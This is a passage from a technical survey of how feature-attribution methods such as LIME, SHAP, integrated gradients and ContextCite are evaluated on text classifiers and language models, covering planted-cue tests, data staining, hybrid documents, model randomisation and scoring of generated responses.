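Without step 4, a low score could mean that the attribution was right and the model had learned something other than the cue. Bastings and colleagues use two accuracy checks on texts with a cue. The model trained on mixed data should get nearly all of them right, and the model trained on the original data should get about half right, which shows that the other words don't give away the label. Their BERT models trained on mixed data averaged 99.91%, and the models trained on the original data got 50%. Planting the cues lowered BERT's accuracy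 on ordinary texts by at most 0.6 percentage points.

These checks show that the cue determines the prediction, but not that the model uses every part of it. Suppose a text is positive when token A comes before token B, and negative when B comes first. A model that looks only for the first planted token gets every test text right, yet an attribution must rank both tokens at the top to get a full score. Bastings and colleagues also inserted single planted tokens into ordinary texts without changing the labels, to make the model less likely to treat the synthetic texts differently from the rest. This should also discourage the shortcut, because a lone planted token then doesn't predict the label. A researcher can also delete each planted token in turn and check that the model's score changes. This is safer than most deletions, because the training data included texts with only one of the tokens.

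### The best method depends on the model and the cue

The table gives precision, the share of top-ranked tokens that belong to the cue. Only the top token counts for a single-token cue, and the top two count for the others. The figures are averages over short film reviews, long film reviews and Wikipedia comments. LIME used 3,000 altered texts and replaced words with the unknown-word token. Integrated gradients explained logits, with a mask-token baseline on BERT and a zero baseline on the recurrent network.

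| Method | BERT: one token | BERT: two together | BERT: order of two | Recurrent: one token | Recurrent: two together | Recurrent: order of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (L2 norm) | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |

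The gradient's L2 norm performs best on BERT and worst on the recurrent network. LIME does well on both, though it finds fewer of the tokens in two-token cues. A method that does well on single-token cues can still do poorly on harder ones, as gradient times input does on the recurrent network.

LIME's results also depended on its settings. For two tokens together in short reviews, its precision on BERT was 0.88 when it replaced tokens with the unknown-word token, 0.62 when it used the mask token and 0.63 when it deleted them. Bastings and colleagues suggest that the unknown-word token did better because the models had met it during training on the task. On Wikipedia comments, LIME found the single token 67% of the time with 100 altered texts and 98% of the time with 1,000.

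The scoring rule may have helped the L2 norm. Bastings and colleagues also measured how many top-ranked tokens a reader must check to find the whole cue. When the cue was two tokens together in long reviews, gradient times input on the recurrent network required an average of 212 tokens, compared with 161 for a random ranking. This suggests that one planted token was often near the bottom, where a signed ranking places evidence against the predicted class. The L2 norm is never negative, so it cannot rank a token low for this reason. Ranking tokens by the absolute size of each method's scores would show how much of the norm's lead on BERT comes from this difference.

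The experiment used one trained model for each condition and included no Shapley method, so it cannot settle a comparison between LIME and SHAP.

### Staining the labels instead of the text

Sippy, Bansal and Weld (2020), in *Data Staining*, compared LIME and SHAP with a greedy method that looks for the words whose removal changes the output most. For each test, they picked two words at random from the dataset and gave every training text containing both words the label that was rarer among those texts. They did not change the texts themselves. The words already occurred in the reviews, so the model did not have to learn an artificial token.

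The researchers trained decision trees, random forests, boosted trees and small neural networks on film, phone and book reviews. They scored explanations only for models that matched the planted rule on at least 90% of unseen texts containing both words, and the average match was 95%. They then explained test texts whose labels the rule had reversed, and counted how many of the two words appeared among the top one to five words in each explanation.

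The greedy method was the best or among the best in most cases, but it consistently did worse than LIME and SHAP on decision trees. SHAP did badly on boosted trees, possibly because Sippy and colleagues used the general version instead of the one designed for trees. They found the greedy method's success surprising because the planted rule depends on an interaction, which the method ignores.

The kind of interaction may explain the result. The greedy method removes one word at a time, which works well when a rule needs both words, as it did here, but can miss words when either one is enough on its own. The stains therefore favoured this method. In an earlier trial with single-word stains, Sippy and colleagues found no significant difference between the methods.

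Using existing words can also lead the model to learn the wrong rule. If "cotton" nearly always appears with "candy", a model may learn a rule about "candy" when the researcher intended "cotton". The model would still pass the 90% check, and a faithful method would lose points for correctly naming "candy". Sippy and colleagues repeated the test with five random stains for each combination of dataset and model, so that such errors would tend to affect all methods equally. The scores are therefore better suited to comparing methods than to measuring how faithful any of them is.

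### Joining texts of different classes

A researcher who cannot retrain the model can join texts with different labels and check whether the words an attribution method marks as evidence for a class come from the text with that label. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, built some of these mixed documents from fragments of newsgroup posts and others from fragments of Yelp reviews. If a classifier assigned a mixed document to electronics, for example, the method scored a hit when the word it ranked highest came from an electronics post.

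This test does not rely on people to highlight important words, since they can miss what a model has learned. For example, the surname "Kolstad" appears 13 times in the newsgroup collection, 11 of them in electronics posts, so a classifier probably treats it as a sign of electronics. An attribution in the paper highlighted the name, but a human annotator had not.

The best method on mixed documents was LIMSSE, a version of LIME that preserves local word order by running the model on random strings of one to six consecutive words. Poerner and colleagues also ran a grammar test in which a network received text such as "the link provided by the editor above" and predicted whether the next verb would be singular or plural. An attribution method succeeded if it ranked "link" highest. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which also passes scores back through the layers, were the most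 consistent across both tests. The grammar test depends on the assumption that the network uses the subject, but in this example the network could also get the right answer from "editor", which is singular too.

In *TextFocus*, Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to transformers. Their test of the same name joins two sentences from the class being explained with two from other classes, in random order and with a separator between them. For long film reviews, they joined only one review from the class being explained with one from another class. They used only texts that the model had classified correctly when shown individually.

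TextFocus measures the share of an attribution that has the right sign for the sentence it falls in. It first divides each score by the length of its sentence. It then adds the positive scores in sentences of the target class to the absolute values of the negative scores in the other sentences, and divides by the sum of all the absolute values. Suppose the target class is positive, a three-word positive sentence gets 0.3, 0.2 and −0.1, and a three-word negative sentence gets −0.2, 0.1 and 0. The equal lengths cancel, so TextFocus is 0.7 / 0.9, or 0.78. A random attribution scores about 0.5.

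These are the average scores on DistilBERT classifiers:

| Method | Short film reviews | Long film reviews | Emotions in tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.918 | 0.830 | 0.943 |
| LIME | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.845 |
| Gradient, gradient times input, DeepLIFT, Gradient SHAP | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

Mariotti and colleagues call integrated gradients the best method overall, considering both faithfulness and computation, although LIME did slightly better on long reviews. The plain gradient may have scored poorly because they averaged it over the embedding dimensions, a rule that did very badly in the tests by Bastings and colleagues.

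The result for Gradient SHAP is harder to explain, because the method should give similar results to integrated gradients when it adds little noise to the input. A gap between 0.5 and 0.9 suggests that the noise or the implementation spoiled the scores. The experiment included neither KernelSHAP nor permutation sampling, so it provides no evidence about standard Shapley estimates for words.

Mariotti and colleagues checked the test in two ways. Integrated gradients scored 0.51 on short reviews with a randomised model, compared with 0.91 with the trained model. When they repeated the same sentence within a text, the ranking of its tokens was much the same in each copy. Both results are reassuring, but a perfect score is not always the right target, because a positive review can contain criticism. A faithful attribution should mark that criticism as negative, even though TextFocus counts this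 as a mistake.

### What methods highlight when nothing matters

A method may also be biased towards certain positions or tokens, such as the start of a text or the full stop. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested for such biases by training models on meaningless data. Each text was a random sequence of 20 tokens. One dataset used only full stops and commas, another used "table", "the" and full stops, and the third shuffled a fixed set of punctuation marks. The labels were also random, so nothing in the texts could predict them, and the models performed at chance level.

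They trained BERT and its successor ModernBERT with ten random seeds each and recorded which token each method ranked first. If neither the method nor the model has a preference, every position should come first equally often. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon distance from that even spread, where 0 means no preference and 1 is the maximum. The word column makes the same comparison for types of token. Both columns are averages over the two models and three datasets:

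| Method | Position | Word |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Gradient times input | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| LIME | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.13 | 0.09 |

The plain gradient had the strongest position preference in five of the six combinations of model and dataset. On ModernBERT, with texts made up of full stops and commas, it heavily favoured the first token. ModernBERT, the newer model, was less prone to position preferences on average but more prone to word preferences.

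Kamp and colleagues attribute much of this to the methods, because different methods favored different tokens on the same model. However, the output of a model trained on random labels may still depend slightly more on the first token than on the others, and an attribution that ranks the first token highest would then be faithful. The experiment shows that a highlight can appear without any evidence in the data, but it cannot fully separate the method's biases from the model's.

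Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did not reveal the plain gradient's bias. On the shuffled punctuation, both tests scored every method close to zero because removing tokens hardly changed the model's output. These scores correctly indicated that the model had learned nothing useful, but not which method was misleading.

In all six combinations, the methods that differed most from the others also had the strongest position preferences. This gives some support to the suspicion that an outlier is more likely to be wrong. But the link is partly mechanical, because if most methods spread their top choices fairly evenly across positions, one that concentrates on the first token will be far from both the other methods and an even spread.

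Kamp and colleagues then trained the models to recognise statements about causes, using three-sentence texts with the sentences in all six possible orders. The preferences were smaller with this meaningful data. On texts containing causes, ModernBERT's distance from an even spread over the three sentences was 0.01 for LIME and 0.11 for Partition SHAP. Researchers can run this reordering check on a real classifier when sentence order should not affect the label.

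### Checking attributions by intervening inside a model

Researchers can also test an attribution by changing a model's internal features. Xie and Al-Moubayed did this with GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the activity of one layer as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given text. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the sentiment of film reviews from these features, then explained the probe with SHAP and gradient methods.

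Next, they changed each feature in the language model itself and recorded how much this shifted its preference between "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word. For a probe with one hidden layer, SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but with the size of the measured effects at only 0.20 to 0.28. None of the three reliably predicted the direction of the effects.

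Agreement among the methods therefore poorly predicted the effects of the interventions. This is weaker evidence against SHAP itself, because the attributions explained the probe while the interventions measured the language model. If a feature mattered to the probe but had little influence on the model's next word, SHAP could describe the probe perfectly and still fail the test. Running the same interventions on the probe would distinguish a bad attribution from a probe that represents the model badly.

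Xie and Al-Moubayed also tested SHAP on 100 pairs of sentences with a known difference. They either deleted the only sentiment word from a sentence or added a clause with clear sentiment to a neutral one. They scored SHAP by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a feature whose activity changed above one whose activity didn't, which is 0.5 by chance. SHAP scored 0.792 for insertions but only 0.520 for deletions.

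The deletions moved the language model's preference between the two words in the expected direction in 77% of cases. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads its effect over many features, so that each change is too small to detect. An attribution may therefore show the effect of something present better than the effect of something missing. This matters when a user asks why a text did not get a positive label, because the reason may be a missing word.

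### Randomising the model

An attribution that stays the same when the model changes completely cannot be describing that model. Zafar and colleagues applied this idea to four transformers and four datasets. They compared attributions for two classifiers that started training with different values in the layers above the pretrained encoder. They also compared attributions for a trained classifier and a copy with those upper layers reset to random values.

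They measured how many of the top 25% of tokens the two attributions shared, as a percentage of all the tokens that either had selected. Random rankings would share about 14% on this measure. These are the averages over the 16 combinations of model and dataset:

| Method | Two trained models | Trained and randomised |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
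| KernelSHAP | 65% | 29% |

Only KernelSHAP clearly distinguished a trained model from a randomised one. The plain gradient selected much the same tokens in both comparisons, which suggests its ranking depended more on the text and the encoder than on the layers that turn the encoder's output into a label. But Zafar and colleagues left the encoder unchanged, so some overlap is legitimate. A stricter test would reset the whole network, preferably one layer at a time, to show when the attributions begin to change.

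The comparison between two trained models is easier to misread, because models can make nearly identical predictions for different reasons. One may rely on "brilliant" and the other on "superb", and the two will agree on every review that contains both words. Faithful attributions should then differ, although Zafar and colleagues expected models with nearly identical predictions to get the same ones. A low overlap means that an explanation may not carry over to a retrained model, but it does not show that the method is wrong. For KernelSHAP, seed noise can also lower the overlap, so the comparison needs two runs on the same model as well.

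### What a planted cue leaves out

A planted cue usually determines the label on its own, while a real review contains many weaker signals that repeat, qualify or contradict one another. A method that finds the cue may still divide credit badly when several words affect the prediction.

The four-word review shows that a test with an easy cue can reveal little about how the methods differ. Suppose someone adds the invented word "xq" to the end of the review and trains the classifier to give the negative class a probability of 0.98 whenever "xq" is present. Without "xq", the classifier works as before. When the methods explain the negative class, "xq" scores 0.94 with leave-one-out, about 0.89 with LIME's default settings and 0.80 with Shapley values. Every other word scores between −0.09 and 0.09. All three methods pass the test by giving "xq" the highest score, although LIME and the Shapley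 values rank the words of the original review in opposite orders.

Harder cues can reveal differences between the methods, but which method does best then depends partly on the type of cue. Bastings et al. and Sippy et al. tested cues that required two words, but neither group tested a cue in which either word was enough, even though such redundancy is common in real reviews. A comparison of LIME with Shapley estimates should include both kinds, along with single-word cues and cues that depend on word order.

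Planting a cue produces a different model from the one a team has deployed, so the test result carries over only if the two models respond to words in similar ways. This is more likely if they share the same architecture, text lengths and training procedure. A method meant to detect such cues must find the planted one, but finding it does not show that the method describes ordinary predictions faithfully. Failure is more informative, provided that the model really uses the cue and the researcher has checked the method's signs and settings, because a method that misses one decisive token has little chance of finding a subtler pattern in the same kind of model.

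## Comparing methods on generated text

Attribution is simplest when a model chooses from a fixed list of classes. A language model that answers a question or summarises a report writes a passage, so the researcher has to turn that passage into a single number before applying any attribution method. The prompt may also run to thousands of tokens, and the model may be able to answer from its training without using the information in the prompt.

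### Choosing a score for a passage

The usual score is the log-probability of a fixed response. The researcher generates one response r to the full prompt p, then computes how probable the model finds that same response after each altered prompt:

log P(r | p) = Σ log P(r_t | p, r_1, …, r_(t−1))

Here r_t is the response's t-th token. Scoring takes one model call per altered prompt and involves no random sampling. Scores can still vary slightly between identical runs because rounding on a GPU can shift the log-probabilities, as Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*.

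Suppose a model answers "Marie Curie" to a question about a biography. The probability of "Marie" is 0.50 with the whole biography in the prompt and 0.02 without the key sentence. The probability of "Curie" is 0.96 in both cases, because it follows "Marie" almost automatically. Removing the key sentence therefore lowers the log-probability of the answer by 3.2, all of it due to "Marie". An attribution for "Curie" alone would give the key sentence a score of zero.

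In a long response, many tiny effects can outweigh a large effect on the one fact the user cares about. If removing a sentence from the input lowers the log-probability of each of 200 tokens by 0.01, the response's total log-probability falls by 2.0. It falls by only 1.6 if the probability of one crucial name drops from 0.50 to 0.10. *ContextCite* (2024) avoids much of this problem by splitting the response into sentences and explaining each separately.

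The logit of a single next token is a useful score to explain when that token carries the answer. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) explains the first token of the answer in one of its tests. The score is less useful if the response opens with a word such as "The". A raw logit can also change while the token's probability stays the same.

Researchers can contrast two tokens to study why a model wrote one and not the other. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains the logit of a wrong token minus the logit of a right one, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. In one case, the prompt asked for a Shakespearean travel itinerary without commas, but the model put a comma after "In the land of thy golden halls". The paper explained the comma's logit minus the logit of "and".

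The attribution depends on which right token is compared with the error, though perhaps not heavily. When Tan and colleagues tried three other right tokens in each of 12 cases, an average of 7.5 of the ten tokens that most favoured the error stayed the same. It is harder to find a suitable pair of wrong and right tokens. They required that substituting the right token put the response back on course, and only 17% to 41% of failures, depending on the benchmark, yielded a usable pair.

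Some commercial services return text without probabilities, so the researcher has to generate a new response to each altered prompt and measure its similarity to the original response. Similarity in wording can be misleading. If the original is "The bridge opened in 1932" and every word counts equally, "The bridge opened in 1923" has a cosine similarity of 0.80, while the correct reply "In 1932" has only 0.63. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) instead checks whether the new text logically implies the original sentence. This check would accept a change of wording but reject a change of date.

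### When the model reasons before it answers

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before the answer, and the researcher has to decide what to do with that reasoning when changing the prompt. Suppose the reasoning includes "the report says the bridge opened in 1932". If the researcher removes that sentence from the report but keeps the reasoning, the model can copy the date from the reasoning. The probability of "1932" might fall only from 0.99 to 0.98, so the method would assign almost no importance to the source sentence.

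Regenerating the reasoning gives the source credit for its indirect effect too. If c is a chain of reasoning and p′ is the altered prompt, the probability of the answer becomes an average over the chains the model might write:

P(r | p′) = Σ P(c | p′) × P(r | p′, c)

The researcher estimates this average by sampling. If the model answers "1932" in 18 of 20 runs with the full report and 8 of 20 without the sentence, the estimated effect is 0.50. Each proportion has a standard error of up to about 0.11, so detecting small effects takes many more runs, and each run must generate the whole chain.

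Keeping the reasoning fixed tests what the model used at the last step, while regenerating it tests whether the source mattered at all. A compromise is to explain the joint log-probability of the original reasoning and answer. This needs no sampling, but it also assigns importance to prompt sentences that affected only the wording of the reasoning.

Tan and colleagues turned off the models' reasoning mode on three of their four benchmarks to make errors easier to locate. They then checked 21 failures with the mode on. The labels stayed the same in 16 cases, the tokens to be contrasted changed in four, and one run never stopped generating. Researchers comparing methods therefore need to fix the reasoning setting before they select errors to explain.

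### What a long prompt costs

A 2,000-token prompt needs 2,001 calls for leave-one-out. Cutting it into 80 sentences of 25 tokens reduces this to 81. A Shapley estimate with 100 calls per sentence needs 8,000. The table also counts the prompt tokens that the model has to process, assuming that random masks keep half the text on average:

| Method | Calls | Prompt tokens processed |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out over tokens | 2,001 | 4.0 million |
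| Leave-one-out over sentences | 81 | 0.16 million |
| The same, then each token of the top three sentences | 156 | 0.31 million |
| Linear surrogate with 64 random masks | 65 | 0.07 million |
| Shapley estimate over sentences | 8,000 | 8.0 million |

These figures are for scoring a fixed response, which the model can process in one pass. Generating a new 200-token response takes 200 sequential steps, so regeneration is much slower for the same number of calls. Prompts for agents, which carry out tasks over many turns, are longer still. Tan and colleagues studied agent prompts that averaged 12,374 tokens. At that length, explaining one output with leave-one-out over tokens would require processing about 153 million tokens. They used a method that needs only a forward and a backward pass, but it requires access to the model's internals.

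A smaller proxy model can replace the large target model during the search for important sentences. *AttriBoT* (2024) combines proxy models with a search that scores large blocks of text before their parts. In its tests, smaller proxies produced attributions that matched the target model's less closely.

### ContextCite: a sparse surrogate over sentences

ContextCite adapts LIME's linear surrogate to prompts that contain source documents:

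1. It generates a response to the full prompt and picks the sentence to explain.
2. It splits the source text into sentences and draws random masks, typically keeping each sentence with a probability of one half.
3. It computes the probability of the original response for each mask and converts it to log-odds.
4. It fits a linear model to the log-odds with LASSO, a regression that penalises the sum of the absolute coefficients.
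5. It reports each coefficient as the score of one source sentence.

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) applies the same procedure to individual tokens. The conversion to log-odds changes little for a long response, because the response's probability p is tiny and log(p/(1 − p)) is then almost equal to log p. LASSO sets most coefficients to exactly zero, so if the model relies on only a few sentences, the method can find them with fewer masks than there are sentences. It is common to use 32 to 256 masks.

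The four-word review can illustrate what the coefficients measure if its words stand for four source sentences and its 16 outputs are the probability that a language model answers "positive". With every mask drawn equally often and no penalty, each word of praise gets a coefficient of 0.57 and "funny" gets 1.24. A LASSO penalty of 0.01, applied directly to the zeros and ones, lowers every coefficient by 0.04 and would set any coefficient below 0.04 to zero. Leave-one-out on the same scale gives 0 to each word of praise and 1.36 to "funny".

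With half the sentences missing, the coefficients of ContextCite's surrogate approach the Banzhaf values of the log-odds, which average each sentence's effect over all combinations of the others. This is a different quantity from leave-one-out, which *AttriBoT* says the surrogate approximates. A test that treats leave-one-out scores as correct will give ContextCite a lower score for crediting redundant sentences, even when the credit correctly reflects their effect across those combinations.

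The evidence for sparsity has a related weakness. *ContextCite* examined responses by Llama-3-8B to 1,000 examples each from a news dataset and a question-answering dataset. It counted a source as relevant if removing that source alone changed the probability of a response sentence by a factor of at least two. This count can miss relevant sources when two of them state the same fact.

### Coarse units first, and scores without probabilities

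MExGen, introduced in 2024, makes fewer calls to the model by working at several levels. It scores the sentences of a document, splits the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words, and scores those while leaving most of the text in larger units. At each level it uses either a version of LIME that removes only a few units at a time or a version of the Shapley value that considers only neighbouring units. Both keep the number of calls roughly proportional to the number of units. MExGen can explain log-probabilities or, if the service doesn't provide them, the similarity of regenerated text to the original output. Its developers reported that its attributions for summaries and answers to questions were more faithful than those of existing methods.

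A method of this kind can't recover from a mistake at the top level. If leave-one-out gives a score of zero to two sentences that repeat the same fact, the method will split neither, and the decisive words will never get a score. Scoring sentences with random masks as well as single removals helps guard against this and takes little extra compute.

TokenSHAP, also from 2024, works entirely from regenerated text:

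1. It removes each token once and then draws further random combinations.
2. It has the model answer every shortened prompt.
3. It measures how similar each answer is to the original, for example by comparing TF-IDF word weights.
4. It gives each token the average similarity of the prompts that contain it minus the average for the prompts that don't.
5. It rescales the results.

TokenSHAP's formula does not give Shapley values, despite the method's name. If the 16 outputs of the four-word review were similarities and TokenSHAP used every mask once, it would give 0.09 to each word of praise and 0.10 to "funny" before rescaling, which are again the Banzhaf values. If it used only the four single removals from its first step, it would give each word of praise −0.03, although none of these words lowers the output. For example, the prompts that contain "superb" include the one without "funny",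 which lowers their average. A comparison that reports TokenSHAP should therefore state how many random combinations the method added to the single removals.

### Searching for the few interactions that matter

Eighty sentences form 3,160 pairs and 82,160 groups of three, too many to test one by one. SPEX, published in 2025, assumes that only a few groups affect the output noticeably. It writes the value function v(S) as a sum of terms, one for each group, and each term changes sign when the mask removes one more member of its group. SPEX chooses masks in a pattern borrowed from error-correcting codes, so that the outputs show which terms are large without a separate test for each. It then estimates the size of those terms.

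SPEX can handle about 1,000 units, but it needs tens of thousands of model calls. ProxySPEX, from the same year, uses the observation that when a large group of units interacts, its smaller subgroups usually do too. It fits decision trees, which are good at learning such nested patterns, to the model's outputs for random masks. It then extracts the strongest interactions from the trees and refits their sizes. In the reported experiments, ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many calls as SPEX and reconstructed model outputs about 20% more faithfully than methods that give each unit a single number.

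Part of that advantage comes from including interaction terms, which let a model represent functions that a list of separate scores cannot, such as the four-word review's rule that any one word of praise is enough. A user who wants one number per sentence still has to divide each interaction among the sentences, and so must again choose between Shapley values and other rules.

### New methods tested by their developers

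Most recent comparisons on generated text come from researchers who propose a method and report that it does best or close to best. Shilpika and colleagues compared theirs with LIME, occlusion, two gradient methods and ReAgent, which scores a token by replacing it with plausible alternatives. They used six models with at most 1.7 billion parameters and only seven prompts, with one fixed response per model and decoding setting. They evaluated the methods using infidelity, an AOPC deletion curve, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. They conclude that their method was better than the others or close to them in most cases, but seven prompts are weak evidence for this.

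Their method extends input marginalisation to models that read from left to right. It compares the probability of the response under the real prompt with its average probability over every token that could fill position i:

A_i = log [P(r | p) / Σ P(r | p with w at i) × P(w | rest of p)]

The sum covers every token w in the vocabulary. A left-to-right model gives the probability of w based only on the words before it. Bayes' rule also accounts for the words after it, since P(w | rest of p) is proportional to P(w | earlier words) × P(later words | earlier words, w). GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so trying each one at every position of a 40-token prompt means evaluating about two million prompts.

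The method needs no settings beyond the model and the response, but it tends to score predictable tokens near zero, as input marginalisation does. Shilpika and colleagues also used replacement in their deletion curve, which may have favoured their method.

HETA multiplies two quantities for each token. One measures how much information flows from the token to the output through the attention layers. The other adds the curvature of the log-probability around the token's embedding to the change in the output distribution when the software masks the token. Pramanik and colleagues scored it with the uncorrected soft tests, where higher is better. The table gives their results on LongRA, which separates related words such as "Japan" and "Tokyo" with distracting sentences:

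| Method | GPT-J 6B: comprehensiveness | GPT-J 6B: sufficiency | Llama-3.1 70B: comprehensiveness | Llama-3.1 70B: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HETA | 10.3 | 2.31 | 9.9 | 2.60 |
| Hidden-state matching | 2.05 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.87 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| ReAgent | 1.68 | 0.37 | 1.55 | 0.36 |
| ContextCite | 1.42 | 0.03 | 1.17 | 0.58 |
| Attention rollout | 0.41 | −0.01 | −1.48 | 0.01 |

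Hidden-state matching compares the model's internal representations of answer and prompt tokens, and attention rollout combines attention weights across layers. HETA leads by a wide margin, but the size of the lead is hard to interpret because Huang and Chan found that these tests reward methods for how much text they keep. ReAgent ranks fourth here on comprehensiveness for GPT-J and behind ContextCite on sufficiency for Llama, so Pramanik and colleagues' own figures contradict their statement that it consistently ranks second.

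They also built 2,000 prompts, each combining an irrelevant story with a science passage and a question about the passage. Two language models marked the relevant words, and the score is the share of attribution on important tokens in the science passage minus the share on those in the story. Since the shares sum to at most 1, the score cannot exceed 1, yet HETA's results range from 4.25 to 5.10. The published definition must differ from the calculation, so these figures cannot be used as evidence.

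Tan and colleagues used a masking test to compare attribution methods developed by others, one of which they chose for their main study. For each of 60 failures across instruction following, coding, mathematics and agent tasks, they masked the top-ranked prompt tokens until the model's first choice was no longer the wrong token. AttnLRP and CP-LRP, two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, needed an average of 1.7 and 2.0 masked tokens, respectively, and succeeded every time. The plain gradient needed an average of 3.7 and succeeded in 96.7% of cases.

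The gap between the gradient and the two relevance methods, AttnLRP and CP-LRP, is large enough to be useful, but the gap between AttnLRP and CP-LRP is not. Tan and colleagues left out LIME and Shapley estimates, so the result doesn't show how either would compare. The published figures also lack a random control, and masking the prompt may move the model from one wrong token to another. In the itinerary case, Tan and colleagues preferred the relevance methods because they highlighted "not allowed" and "commas", while the gradient highlighted "Japan". That preference rests on plausibility, since the model may have broken the rule because it paid too little attention to "not allowed" and "commas".

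### Sentence attributions without model access

Rezaee and colleagues trained a small network to predict which prompt sentences influenced a given response sentence. The network learns from prompts and responses collected from the target model, then explains new responses without calling that model again. They compared it with two sentence-level versions of LIME, one based on the log-probability of the original sentence and one on regenerated text.

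Their agreement tables compare the sentences that methods choose when Llama-3.1-8B writes a short biography from a list of facts. The tables show how often one method's top sentence has one of the two highest distinct scores under another. LIME's top sentence did so under leave-one-out in 76% of cases, compared with 49% for Gradient SHAP, 43% for attention and 12% for attention rollout. LIME and leave-one-out both remove sentences and score the original text, so their agreement is unsurprising.

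The measure's results depend heavily on which method serves as the reference, so they should not decide a ranking. Simple matching of words between the facts and the biography scores 100% against LIME, but LIME scores only 17% against word matching. The new network's top choice met the condition under regenerated-text LIME in 70% of cases, while LIME's top choice met it under the new network in 40%.

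Rezaee and colleagues test faithfulness with generative versions of the deletion tests. Sufficiency measures how well the original generated sentence is preserved when the model sees only the selected prompt sentences, and comprehensiveness measures how well it is preserved when those prompt sentences are removed. High sufficiency and low comprehensiveness are good, the reverse of ERASER's convention, so anyone combining results from several papers has to check the direction of each score.

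### Rankings change between papers

DePass is an example of a method that ranks differently depending on who tests it. It splits each internal representation into one part per prompt token and carries the parts forward through the network while holding attention weights and neuron activations fixed. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), who developed it, report in *DePass* that it had higher comprehensiveness than gradient and attention methods on Llama-2-13B, with little difference in sufficiency. One of their two datasets was Known 1000, which has prompts such as "Audible.com is owned by".

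Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, tested DePass against their own method, LTP, which traces the answer token backwards through the network. Their score is the probability preserved by keeping the top tokens minus the probability left after removing them, summarised over several cut-offs. Higher is better. These are the results on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Method | Known 1000 | SQuAD questions | IMDb reviews |
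|---|---|---|---|
| LTP | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |
| Mean attention | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| DePass | 16.28 | 59.16 | −15.84 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Attention rollout | 2.46 | 28.85 | 7.14 |
| Random | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |

DePass does worse than mean attention on Known 1000 and much worse than random on IMDb. The two papers used different models. They also differed in how they removed tokens. Hong and colleagues built a new prompt from the remaining tokens, while Jantsch and colleagues replaced the embeddings with zeros. Either difference could explain the reversal, but neither paper separates their effects.

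The ranking of integrated gradients is no more stable. It comfortably beats the random baseline on SQuAD here, but scores below random for comprehensiveness in Huang and Chan's corrected test on Llama-3.1-70B. In the LongRA comprehensiveness results, it ranks third of ten methods with GPT-J and eighth with Llama. Results are more consistent across papers for attention rollout, which does poorly in most of these tests. No published ranking is therefore a safe guide to a new combination of model, task and removal rule, and any newly proposed method's lead needs independent confirmation.

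### Replacing words with fluent alternatives

In 2024, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh proposed a test that keeps the prompt fluent instead of masking or deleting tokens. A second language model rewrites only the tokens that the attribution method ranks as most important. An attribution scores well if rewriting only a few of these tokens changes the output of the model being explained.

The rewritten prompts are closer to ordinary text, but a replacement adds information as well as removing it. If the editor changes "Paris" to "Lyon", the new output may reflect the presence of "Lyon" more than the absence of "Paris". The result also depends on the editor's skill, because an editor that misses a replacement that would change the output can make a sound attribution look wrong. Comparisons should therefore use the same editor and the same number of attempts for every method, and include a control in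 which the editor rewrites randomly chosen tokens.

A replacement can also improve an output without confirming the attribution. Llama-3.2-1B gave a confused reply to a prompt with the headings "Passage" and "Question". Shilpika and colleagues found a negative score for "age", the second token of "Passage", and saw that the model gave "entence" a higher probability in that position. Changing the heading to "Sentence" produced a clear answer, and so did the nonsense word "Passentence". But the negative score implies that a different token would make the original, confused reply more probable, and the experiment did not test this.

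### What the model already knows

Comprehensiveness relies on the output becoming less probable when the researcher removes the evidence for it, but a language model can often write the same answer from general knowledge. Suppose a source says that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932, and the model gives "1932" a probability of 0.90 with the source and 0.60 without it. Even a perfect attribution can then score only 0.30. For an obscure bridge, where the probability might be 0.90 with the source and 0.01 without it, a perfect attribution could score 0.89.

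In experiments by Hong and colleagues, Llama-2-7B completed 57.5% of factual statements correctly with no supporting text. Adding a false claim to the prompt reduced accuracy to 10.2%. Masking the tokens that DePass linked to a signal of untruthfulness inside the model raised accuracy to 43.1%, compared with 25.7% when an earlier method masked the same number of tokens. DePass did better in 10 of the 12 combinations of six models and two datasets.

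False claims in a source make its influence easier to see, because the model's general knowledge would lead it to a different answer. But they also conflict with that knowledge, which ordinary documents rarely do. Invented people and places avoid this conflict, and the model can't answer questions about them from prior knowledge. A large model can answer the science questions that Pramanik and colleagues used without relying on the passage. For example, it knows that photosynthesis takes place mainly in leaves, so a faithful attribution might credit the question and give the passage little weight.

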